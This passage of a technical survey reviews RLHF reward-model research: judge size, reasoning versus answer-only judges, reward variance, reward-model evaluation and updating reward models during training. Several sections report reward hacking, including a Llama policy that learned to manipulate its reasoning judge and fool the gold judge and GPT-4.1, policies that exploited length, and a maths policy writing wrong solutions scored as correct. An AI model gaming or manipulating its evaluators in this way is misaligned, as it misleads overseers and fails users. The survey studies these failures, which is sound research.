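| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals lie wholly above zero. Raychev and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the recorded comparisons, so the intervals don't include variation from retraining the same policy.

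Further training of a single judge produced the same mismatch between accuracy and policy quality. Over 300 training steps, the accuracy of a 4B reasoning judge rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, but the step-250 checkpoint, at 79.2%, trained a better policy than the final one. The last three points of accuracy on old stories didn't help the judge with the stories the policy later wrote.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak, losing an average of 130 Elo points by the end of training, compared with 60 under answer-only judges. One 4B policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then dropped to 501 over the next 140 steps, while its rating from the reasoning judge kept rising. The gold judge would prefer the earlier version in about 85% of comparisons, but a developer who had only the reasoning judge's ratings would have kept the later one.

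With a 4B reasoning judge, larger policies reached this turning point sooner. The 8B policy peaked near step 130 and the 4B policy near step 320, while the two smallest were still close to their best at the end, around step 460. This is consistent with more capable policies finding a judge's weaknesses faster. But with a 4B answer-only judge, the 8B policy peaked at step 450 and the 4B policy at step 420, so a large policy doesn't always peak early, even with a smaller judge.

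Raychev and colleagues can't say why the reasoning judges did worse, because they changed the training method along with the format. The answer-only judges learned by imitating verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement with GRPO, which rewarded a correct verdict regardless of the reasoning behind it. They hypothesize that the reasoning judges may have learned arguments that lead to the right verdict on Reddit stories but fail on the policy's stories.

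The strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, β, also had a large effect. The team tried five values between 0.1 and 0.002 with an answer-only judge, and the weakest penalty gave the highest gold rating. Over these relatively short runs, stronger penalties reduced quality on balance.

### How far to trust the gold judge

All these rankings depend on a gold judge trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories, which may not reliably judge stories from a heavily trained policy. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the best outputs from the 4B policy trained with the 4B answer-only judge began with the same line. Human readers would presumably tire of that, but the gold judge compares only two stories at a time, so its scores don't account for the repetition.

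The gold judge is an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share biases with the answer-only judges. That would give the policies trained with those judges an advantage unrelated to writing quality. To check, the team had a different model, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, compare stories from the two kinds of policy. They used 40 prompts in each of two settings, both with a 4B policy.

The second judge preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, 17 of 40 with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges. Raychev and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the 95% interval for the combined share, 42% to 63%, includes an even split.

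The check is more informative about the size of the advantage. The gold ratings put the answer-only policies 135 and 269 points ahead in these two settings, which corresponds to winning 69% and 82% of comparisons, or about 60 of the 80. The second judge's count of 42 is far below that. Its verdicts are consistent with a small advantage or none, but clearly not with the one in the gold ratings. The second judge used different written criteria and was given each pair in only one order, so its verdicts are not a better standard. Human readers would have to decide which judge is more accurate.

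These doubts apply less to the effect of judge size. The answer-only judges all have the same format and training method, so a shared habit can't as easily explain why the larger ones trained better policies. A larger judge could still be better at copying the gold judge's errors.

### Reasoning judges in a second experiment

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale ran a similar experiment on general instructions earlier in 2026. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to predict its scores, then used the fine-tuned models to train three policies with GRPO: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

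The first experiments used judges without reasoning, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Most policies eventually received the highest possible score from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score before it, but neither the 14B judge nor a KL penalty prevented it. A larger judge would therefore help a developer who stops training in time, but training for too long would produce a bad policy at any of these sizes.

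Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The policies' gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, in contrast to the creative-writing results. Fixed tests would not have predicted this, because the 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14B judge without reasoning did (85.9 versus 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement).

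But when Liu and colleagues read the answers of the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to manipulate the judge instead of helping the user. They inspected more than 100 examples and found this pattern in all of them. The manipulation also worked on the gold judge and on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where this 8B policy scored above several much larger models on creative writing. A rising gold score normally counts as evidence against overoptimization, but in this run overoptimization caused the rise.

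How a judge learned to reason made a large difference. Liu and colleagues first trained their successful judges to imitate the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, then trained them with GRPO. When the team skipped the imitation, the reasoning judges led to the same decline in gold scores as judges without reasoning. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO alone, and their gold judge wrote no reasoning to imitate. The two studies therefore agree about reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone.

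Imitating the gold judge may have made the judges better, or it may have passed on the gold judge's systematic errors. The second possibility is hard to rule out because the judges and the gold judge both misjudged the manipulative answers.

Policies reached higher gold scores when the judge reasoned for longer. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge, which wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before giving a score. Gold scores fell most for policies trained with the 43-token judge, and policies trained with the 982-token judge did best on average. Running the reasoning judges took 32 GPUs, as many as training the policy, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. Because of these compute demands, the team did not train reasoning judges larger than 8B.

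### Scalar reward models from 7B to 72B

For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained scalar reward models across a wider range of sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and used each to train the same 7B policy. The largest reward model gave the best results on Arena-Hard after a correction for style. The policy trained with it also scored about three points higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, than the one trained with the 7B reward model. On programming, the choice of reward model changed scores by less than one point.

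The policy trained with the 7B reward model mostly learned to write longer answers. It scored much better on Arena-Hard without the correction for style than with it, and its answers grew longer as the reward rose. With the 72B reward model, answer length stayed much more stable.

This may help explain why Hou and colleagues found the smaller reward model better on AlignBench. If the language model that graded the answers gave longer ones higher scores, a reward model that encouraged length would have had an advantage. Hou and colleagues don't report a correction for style on that test, so the cause they propose, overfitting to noise in the preference data, remains possible.

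Small reward models also made training less stable. In one set of runs with the 7B reward model, training collapsed soon after about 350 steps. NVIDIA extended training to about 950 steps with two changes. The first gave every answer equal weight in an update, which kept long answers from dominating. The second limited each reward to between −1 and 1, so that a few extreme scores couldn't destabilize the policy.

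| Training with the 7B reward model | Best step before collapse | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Equal weight for every answer | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Equal weight and limited rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The first change improved both scores. The last 400 steps raised the uncorrected score by two points and slightly lowered the corrected one, so the policy seems to have learned style during those steps. Stabilizing the training let it run longer but did not make the reward model better at recognizing quality.

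With the 72B reward model, NVIDIA could leave out both changes and the KL penalty. An 8B policy trained this way scored 91.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 90.0 when NVIDIA kept all three. OpenAI had avoided a large reward model for InstructGPT partly to keep training stable, but in NVIDIA's runs, which needed no value model, the large reward model made the policy's training more stable.

Training with a reward model that scored higher on the original RewardBench did not always lead to better results on Arena-Hard. NVIDIA suspects that how well a reward model resisted exploitation mattered more than another point or two of accuracy.

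### Image generators, and a small reward model with more to read

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance found a comparable effect of size in image and video generation, where larger reward models led to better images and videos. They trained reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. The reward model is given two images made from the same prompt and estimates the probability that the answer to whether one is better than the other is "yes". That probability is the reward.

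Small reward models tended to push the generator towards a narrow range of similar, high-scoring outputs. Wu and colleagues measured this by the variance of rewards late in training, which stayed higher with larger reward models. This measure is indirect, because high variance shows that the outputs differ in score, but a generator could produce varied images that all exploit the same flaw in the reward model.

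The size of a reward model can matter less than the information it receives. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes POLAR, a 7B reward model pretrained to distinguish the outputs of different policies. During RLHF, POLAR scores the policy's answer by how consistent it is with a reference answer. Across 20 benchmarks, a Llama-3.1 policy trained with POLAR improved by an average of 9.0% on its starting point. It also scored 6.7% higher than the same policy trained with a 72B reward model from the WorldPM project. The comparison doesn't isolate size, because the reference answers and the unusual pretraining both favored the smaller model. Still, for prompts that already have good reference answers, a small reward model that can use them may work better than one ten times larger that can't.

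## What makes a reward model useful to a given policy

The most accurate reward model doesn't always train the best policy, so developers can't choose one from a benchmark alone. In the story-writing runs of Raychev and colleagues, reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs but mostly trained worse policies. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, and benchmarks usually measure it on answers that the policy being trained might never write.

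### Scores that are too close together

In reinforcement learning, an answer's score changes the policy only to the extent that it differs from the policy's average for that prompt. If a reward model gives all the policy's answers nearly the same score, the policy learns almost nothing, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the spread of these scores the reward variance, defined as the average squared difference between an answer's score and the policy's average score for the same prompt. Suppose a policy writes four different answers to a prompt, each 25% of the time, and two reward models score them as follows.

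| Answer | Narrow reward model | Wide reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Third best | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| Second best | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| Best | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Reward variance | 0.000125 | 0.085 |

Both reward models order all six pairs correctly, so both have 100% pairwise accuracy, but the wide model's scores have 680 times the variance. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, each training step changes that number in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. A step of size 1 raises the probability of the best answer from 25% to 27.6% with the wide scores, but only to 25.1% with the narrow ones.

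Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time it takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

with the variance averaged over the training prompts and measured on the starting policy's answers. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the proxy reward. In the example, the minimum training time would be about nine times as long with the narrow scores. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof also shows that the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. The analysis assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a sample of answers.

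A second theorem shows that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow at improving a policy, while one that orders almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The fast one gives a single good answer a far higher score than everything else, so the policy soon learns to write that answer and the order of the others hardly matters. The proof covers only the simplified kind of policy in the example. Razin and colleagues argue that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train policies well and others train them badly. They don't recommend using inaccurate reward models.

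Unlike PPO, best-of-N uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, even if its scores are close together. This may be one reason benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results.

Multiplying every score by 30 would increase the variance 900-fold, but it would also magnify any errors in the estimated gradient. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments, and it did not change the trends. For their main comparisons, they put all reward models on a common scale, so low variance means that a reward model uses little of its range on this policy's answers.

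GRPO rescales scores automatically by dividing by each group's standard deviation. In the example, this would remove most of the difference between the two reward models. A real reward model's scores are noisier, and a gap of 0.01 may reflect a quirk of wording instead of quality. Dividing by a small standard deviation makes the policy learn from that quirk as strongly as from a real difference. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold in practice for GRPO.

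### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on which answers the policy writes, so the same reward model can suit one policy and not another. In this invented example, a weak policy writes only the first three answers and a strong policy writes only the last three. Each policy's three answers are equally likely.

| Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
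| Off the subject | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| On the subject but wrong | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Partly right | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Right but badly explained | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Right and clear | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Right, clear and complete | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Both reward models rank all six answers correctly. For the weak policy, A's rewards have a variance of 0.06 and B's have almost none. For the strong policy the figures are reversed, so A would train the weak policy quickly and the strong one slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that such a reversal can happen even when the two starting policies give equally good answers on average.

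A reward model can therefore become less useful as the policy grows, even if it makes no more mistakes. If it was trained mainly to separate poor answers from decent ones, it will give similar scores to all the answers from a policy that writes only decent ones. Somewhat similarly, Anthropic's small test reward models showed smaller gaps between policies than the large ones did.

### Six reward models and one policy

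To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an older open language model, and trained it against six reward models. The gold model was ArmoRM, an existing reward model. They trained five of the six reward models on pairs of answers labeled by ArmoRM. The policy generated the pairs for 0% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the reward model, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. They made the sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

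| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The training algorithm was RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt and needs no value model. After one pass through the prompts, the policy's gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

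The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful, because they cover only six reward models, and one combined perfect accuracy with low variance by design. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The comparison with the unmodified ArmoRM is more persuasive. For the first couple of passes, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on ArmoRM itself, which was correct by definition.

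That lead did not last with longer training, because gold reward under the proxies leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance. Developers have more reason to value variance when planning a short run, and accuracy matters more as the run gets longer.

The last two columns also show how a benchmark could mislead a developer. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five on that dataset and the least accurate on the policy's own answers. Reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the policy's answers trained policies poorly and tended to encourage reward hacking.

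Another experiment used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies. The reward models' scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and no single one was best for every policy. The lowest-scoring model's rewards had the highest variance for every policy, and it raised its own reward the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the gold reward equally well. These policies had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the experiments used reward models in place of human judgments, so the results don't show how large the effect is for today's largest policies.

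### How well accuracy predicts the result of training

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8B Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairings. The policy was also an 8B Llama 3 model.

For each pairing, the team divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. The rank correlation between this ratio and the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was a useful guide, but proxies of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

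These correlations probably overstate how useful accuracy is for choosing a reward model. Reversing labels produces reward models that range from good to very bad, and almost any sensible test can distinguish those, but developers usually have to choose among good ones. When Malik and colleagues used eight strong reward models for PPO, the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the trained policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the lowest-scoring reward model produced the best policy.

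Wen and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's answers with ones from the policy's starting model. This raised the correlation slightly for PPO, to 0.65, and lowered it for best-of-N, to 0.64. The result seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' experiment, in which on-policy accuracy was important. The results may differ because the two teams made their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues reversed labels, which makes a reward model worse on every model's answers, so the damage is visible with any set of answers. Razin and colleagues varied which models' answers the reward models were trained on, which produces weaknesses that appear only on answers from certain models.

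The quality of the test answers mattered more than their source. Accuracy best predicted PPO results on pairs that compared a very good answer with a middling one, and best-of-N results on pairs that compared a middling answer with a poor one. PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N does, so the reward model has to score more answers near the top of the quality range. With the number of labels fixed, comparing more answers per prompt also improved the prediction.

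In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim against accuracy, that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, a 2019 language model, to answer factual questions. The reward models were checkpoints from different points in training, with accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness. On all three measures, the best policy came from a checkpoint of moderate accuracy. The paper gives no correlation coefficient.

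This evidence is weak. The reward models that judged the finished policies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% accurate, hardly better than the best checkpoints under test. Each winner was also the single best result among many runs. If accuracy made no difference and the scores were noisy, the winner would probably be a moderately accurate checkpoint, because only a few checkpoints can be close to the maximum accuracy. Reward variance might explain two of the three results, since the winning reward models for relevance and completeness gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones, but the winner for factuality gave less variable rewards.

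Razin et al., Wen et al. and Chen et al. all used reward models to judge the finished policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* used human votes instead. It trained policies with different reward models, collected votes on the policies' answers through a crowdsourcing platform, and checked which of 12 measures of a reward model, taken across 12 domains, best predicted the votes. This is the study that found a negative correlation with the original RewardBench among leading reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, 2025) reports that existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of optimized policies. It recommends using the degree of overoptimization as a tool for designing benchmarks, but not as the end goal.

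### Mistakes on answers the policy actually writes

A reward model's mistake about an answer does no harm in training if the policy never writes that answer. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied how often policies write answers that the reward model misjudges. They trained ten policies and ten reward models from Llama 2 7B on different amounts of StackExchange data, then ran RLHF with every combination. Better policies and better reward models generally gave better results, but only up to a point.

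To find out why, the team had two of the policies answer the same 1,000 prompts. People and the best reward model then chose between the two answers to each prompt. The model's choices differed from people's on about 40% of the pairs, according to the body of the paper, or 35% according to its abstract.

Some of that disagreement would have occurred even with a perfect reward model, because people also disagree with each other. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed on 27% of comparisons. Without a similar figure for Lu and colleagues' annotators, we can't tell how much of the mismatch came from the reward model's errors.

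The mismatch did not shrink as the models grew. When the policies and reward models were based on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the reward model agreed with people 60.5%, 60.7% and 60.4% of the time. On ordinary test pairs, its accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.6%, assuming that the paper's table has its policy and reward model columns swapped, as the units suggest. The larger reward models may have agreed with people no more often because the larger policies' answers were harder to judge, or because disagreement among people left little room for improvement.

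Lu and colleagues then devised a measure, called SEAM, of how much harm a reward model's mistakes could do with a particular policy. For each prompt, it adds up over a set of bad answers

(probability that the policy writes the answer) × (amount by which the reward model overrates it).

If the reward model overrates a bad answer by 2 points but the policy writes it only once in 1,000 attempts, that answer contributes 0.002. A bad answer overrated by only 0.5 points that the policy writes once in 10 attempts contributes 0.05, or 25 times as much. In practice, the team used log probabilities adjusted for length, because long answers always have tiny probabilities.

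The most successful version asked GPT-4 to write 30 bad answers to each prompt. Removing the 20% of training prompts with the worst results improved the trained policy by 4.5%, while removing 20% at random made no significant difference. So at least part of the mismatch was harmful error, not just human disagreement. The least successful version used answers altered word by word until they fooled the reward model, but the policy would almost never have written such answers.

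### Is judging easier than writing?

Choosing a reward model to suit the policy helps only if an available judge can tell the policy's good answers from its bad ones. For their largest models, DeepSeek and NVIDIA build the reward model from the policy or an earlier checkpoint, which makes sense if a model can recognize better answers than it usually writes. Researchers call the difference between these two abilities the generation-verification gap.

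A reward model can help a policy because recognizing a right answer can be easier than producing one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 works. If a policy solves a problem in 20% of independent attempts, at least one of 16 attempts will be right 97% of the time. A reward model that could pick out the right attempt would raise the success rate from 20% to 97%, and training could then make the right answer the policy's usual one. Hou and colleagues' reward models had some of this ability, since best-of-N with them gave better answers than the trained policy did.

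A judge has the greatest advantage over the policy when answers can be checked easily and completely. A proof assistant, for example, can verify each step of a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find. A judge can also benefit from information or time that the policy didn't have, such as a reference answer, a search engine or a long period of reasoning.

For many other tasks, it is only an assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Checking a stated date requires knowing it or looking it up, and the policy needed the same knowledge to write it. Showing that a program has no security flaw can be harder than writing the program, because the judge has to consider every possible input. A reader can check the sources a research report cites but may not notice that it omits an important one. Evidence about whether advice was good may arrive years later.

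Training can also close an initial gap. The policy learns to write what the judge approves of, so its remaining mistakes are increasingly ones the judge can't detect. In experiments at Meta and Yale, an 8B policy that learned to manipulate a reasoning judge also fooled a much larger gold judge. A gap measured on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of a gap on answers the policy has learned to write for that judge.

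The gap also compares how well a model judges with how well it writes, and a stronger policy's accuracy may exceed both. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems and judges solutions correctly 80% of the time. It could learn a lot from its own judgments. But if a new policy solves 90% of the same problems and the judge is still right 80% of the time, the judge will be wrong about 20% of the policy's solutions, when only 10% of those solutions are wrong.

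### What a weaker judge can save in human labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how useful such a judge is for measuring a model that outperforms it. They first show that the judge can rank two models in the wrong order. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One model answers the same 80 correctly plus 5 more, and another answers the same 80 plus 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, each model loses a point for every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong, and the scores become 95 and 85. A policy rewarded by this judge would get a higher reward by copying the judge's mistakes.

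A developer can correct for such bias with a small number of human labels. Suppose the judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 200, it approves 82% and people approve 74%. The judge's approval rate is 8 points too high on that sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 72%. The value of this method depends on how many human labels it saves compared with using people alone.

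The answer depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. With an unlimited supply of free judgements, the best possible method makes each human label worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge agrees with people no more often than the model's answers are right, ρ² is at most one half. Each human label is then worth at most two, however many answers the judge marks.

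Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. A judge that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time but saves them no work. The table shows three judges that are more useful.

| Judge's mistakes | Answers it marks wrong | How many of those are wrong | What 1,000 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 right answers | 200 | 100 | 1,800 |
| Rejects 50 right answers, accepts 50 wrong ones | 100 | 50 | about 1,250 |
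| Rejects 10 right answers | 110 | 100 | about 9,900 |

The first two judges make as many mistakes as the model does. Even with the better of the two, an answer that the judge rejects is as likely to be right as wrong, so people still have to check it. The third judge makes a tenth as many mistakes, and its rejections are nearly always correct. In general, if the judge makes a fraction f as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/f.

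The theorem assumes that every answer is marked either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the judge agrees with people at least half the time. It covers only methods that give the correct result on average and use only the marks, without modeling which questions are hard. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for the correction method described above. Choosing more carefully which answers to label could save somewhat more labels, though in their tests it rarely saved many more with the strongest models.

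They also measured the savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. With right-or-wrong marks, the value of a human label stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two, especially on MMLU. Those models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

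The limit applies to tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible where judging is much easier, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialized judge. The limit also concerns measuring a policy, not training one. A reward model can still improve a policy more capable than itself. InstructGPT's 6B reward model did this with a 175B policy, and students in weak-to-strong experiments often became more accurate than the models that labeled their data.

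The formula still matters for RLHF, because a developer has to check whether a rising proxy reward reflects real improvement. Suppose a reward model matches people on 72% of comparisons, about as often as InstructGPT's did, and a policy wins half its comparisons against a rival. If the reward model's mistakes are equally common in both directions, ρ is 0.44, and 1,000 human comparisons combined with its scores give the same precision as about 1,240 human comparisons alone. The reward model can score millions of answers during training, but measuring the result to a given precision would still take about four-fifths as many human judgements as it would without the reward model.

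## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

Training changes what the policy writes, so a reward model trained on the starting policy's answers soon has to score answers unlike any in its training data. When Gao and colleagues estimated the gain from replacing the reward model during a run, they assumed that each new one would score the current answers as accurately as the first scored the original ones. To meet that condition, a developer needs new information about the current answers.

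In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic retrained their reward models and policies about once a week, using new human feedback. Crowdworkers talked to each new policy, and their choices between its answers became training data for the next reward model. Crowdworkers rated the resulting policies well above those trained only on the earlier, fixed dataset. The weekly data also contained more very good answers, though Anthropic measured this with its own reward models. The team also ran experiments with the amount of data held fixed, to check that the improvement didn't come only from having more comparisons. Meta used a weekly refresh with Llama 2 too, but had no similar test of refreshed against fixed data.

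Weekly labeling is slow and expensive, and several later trials look for a substitute.

### Why more old comparisons may not help

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Johannes Ackermann, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama argue that a reward model can still need updates during policy training, even if a developer collects unlimited comparisons before training starts.

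Reward model training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the starting policy's answers. With more and more comparisons, it approaches the best fit that the network can achieve on those answers. But during reinforcement learning the reward model scores the current policy's answers, and the lowest loss on those may require different weights. By definition, the old best fit can't do better on the new answers than the new best fit does:

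loss on new answers (old best fit) ≥ loss on new answers (new best fit).

If the network could represent people's preferences exactly, one set of weights would be best for both kinds of answer, and the two losses would be equal. Ackermann and colleagues assume that it can't, so it must make some errors. Training shifts these errors to answers that the starting policy seldom writes, because they add least to the training loss there.

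Suppose that answers improve with length up to 300 words and get worse after that. Suppose also that a simple reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per word. The starting policy mostly writes between 100 and 300 words, so the best fit adds points for each word and orders nearly every pair correctly. The policy then learns to write longer answers. Once they run from 300 to 500 words, the same reward model orders every pair wrongly, and the best fit would subtract points for each word. A million more comparisons from the starting policy wouldn't correct this, because the longer answer is better in nearly all of them. A more flexible network could learn the full relationship between length and quality from those comparisons, because the starting policy occasionally writes 400 words.

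The error in the reward model's fit carries over to the policy, because each policy update uses the reward model's scores. Ordinary RLHF may therefore settle on a worse policy than the same network could have produced, however long training lasts.

The proof shows that a gap can remain, but not how large it is. A larger reward model can usually match people's real preferences more closely, so it should have less of this particular error. That fits Gao and colleagues' finding that overoptimization weakened as their proxy reward models grew. But real datasets are finite, and even a very flexible network can incorrectly score kinds of answers that are rare in its training data.

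### Reweighting the comparisons a developer already has

Ackermann and colleagues propose to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, counting some of them more heavily than others. The weight of a pair is the probability that the current policy would write both answers, divided by the probability that the starting policy would:

weight = [π_now(A) × π_now(B)] / [π_start(A) × π_start(B)].

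Importance weighting needs no new answers or labels. If the current policy is four times as likely as the old one to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair gets a weight of 2. The weight doesn't depend on which answer the person chose, because preferences between two given answers stay the same whichever policy wrote them. In the example about length, the rare pairs of long answers would gain weight until the reward model learned to subtract points.

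With enough data, the weighted reward model approaches the best fit for the current policy, but the amount needed can be very large. The team proves an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a largest weight ten times as high requires a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the same bound. At a KL distance of 10 nats, the policy typically gives its own answers about 22,000 times their original probability. A pair of them then has a weight of about 485 million, so a few pairs would determine the whole fit.

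To prevent this, the team flattened the weights in its language experiments, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001, which alone turns a weight of 485 million into 1.02. The experiments therefore tested a much milder correction than the one in the theory.

The team retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. The KL penalty normally keeps the policy close to the starting model. The team changed it to keep the policy close to the one from the previous stage, where the retrained reward model should be more reliable. An 8B reward model served as the gold model, and the table shows how often it scored the trained policy's answer higher than a reference answer from the dataset.

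| Policy | Task | Fixed reward model | Reward model retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B | Chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The full method did best in every comparison, by a wide margin on summaries and by about three points on chat. Only the first row averages several runs. The 2.8B policy's 28-point gain is partly due to its poor result with the fixed reward model, where it scored well below the 1B policy. When GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the labels and judged the results, the method raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

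It is less clear how much of this came from the reward model. In a separate set of single runs with Pythia 1B, PPO with a fixed reward model reached 59.6%. Changing only the KL penalty raised that to 67.5%, and adding the reweighted reward model raised it to 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from changing the penalty. The remaining four points aren't far above the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of two to three points in the main experiment. Weakening the original penalty also helped PPO, but not as much as the full method.

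Reweighting the old comparisons also can't teach the reward model about kinds of answers that the starting policy never produced in the dataset. A policy that has learned something new is likely to write such answers.

### New labels from a program

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gets new labels for mathematics problems by checking answers with a program. The policy is a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model. The reward model, also 1.5B, takes the problem, the policy's solution and a reference answer as input.

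At each training step, the policy writes 16 solutions per problem, and GRPO updates the policy using the reward model's scores. The reward model then trains on one pair of solutions per problem. The better solution is one that the policy wrote and the program accepted. To make the worse one, a language model rewrites the accepted solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the program confirms that the answer is wrong. If this produces no usable pair, the team leaves the problem out of that reward model update.

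The program rejects many correct solutions, but those it accepts are usually correct. On a set of test solutions, it accepted 360, of which 345 were correct. It also rejected 204 correct solutions, 37% of all the correct ones, often because it couldn't find an answer in an unusual format. Hong and colleagues use only the solutions it accepts as examples of good solutions and rely on the reward model to identify other good ones.

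With the reward model fixed, accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem test drawn from MATH, fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward rose to nearly 1, the maximum. The policy had found wrong solutions that the reward model scored as correct. The same set-up scored 29.7% in the final results, so the decline apparently continued. When the reward model was updated along with the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%.

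The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout the updates. That accuracy would not have shown a developer that the updated reward model was better, even though it trained a working policy while the fixed one ruined the policy. The updates may have helped because both solutions in a pair share the current policy's style and differ mainly in correctness, which teaches the reward model to ignore stylistic tricks the policy has picked up.

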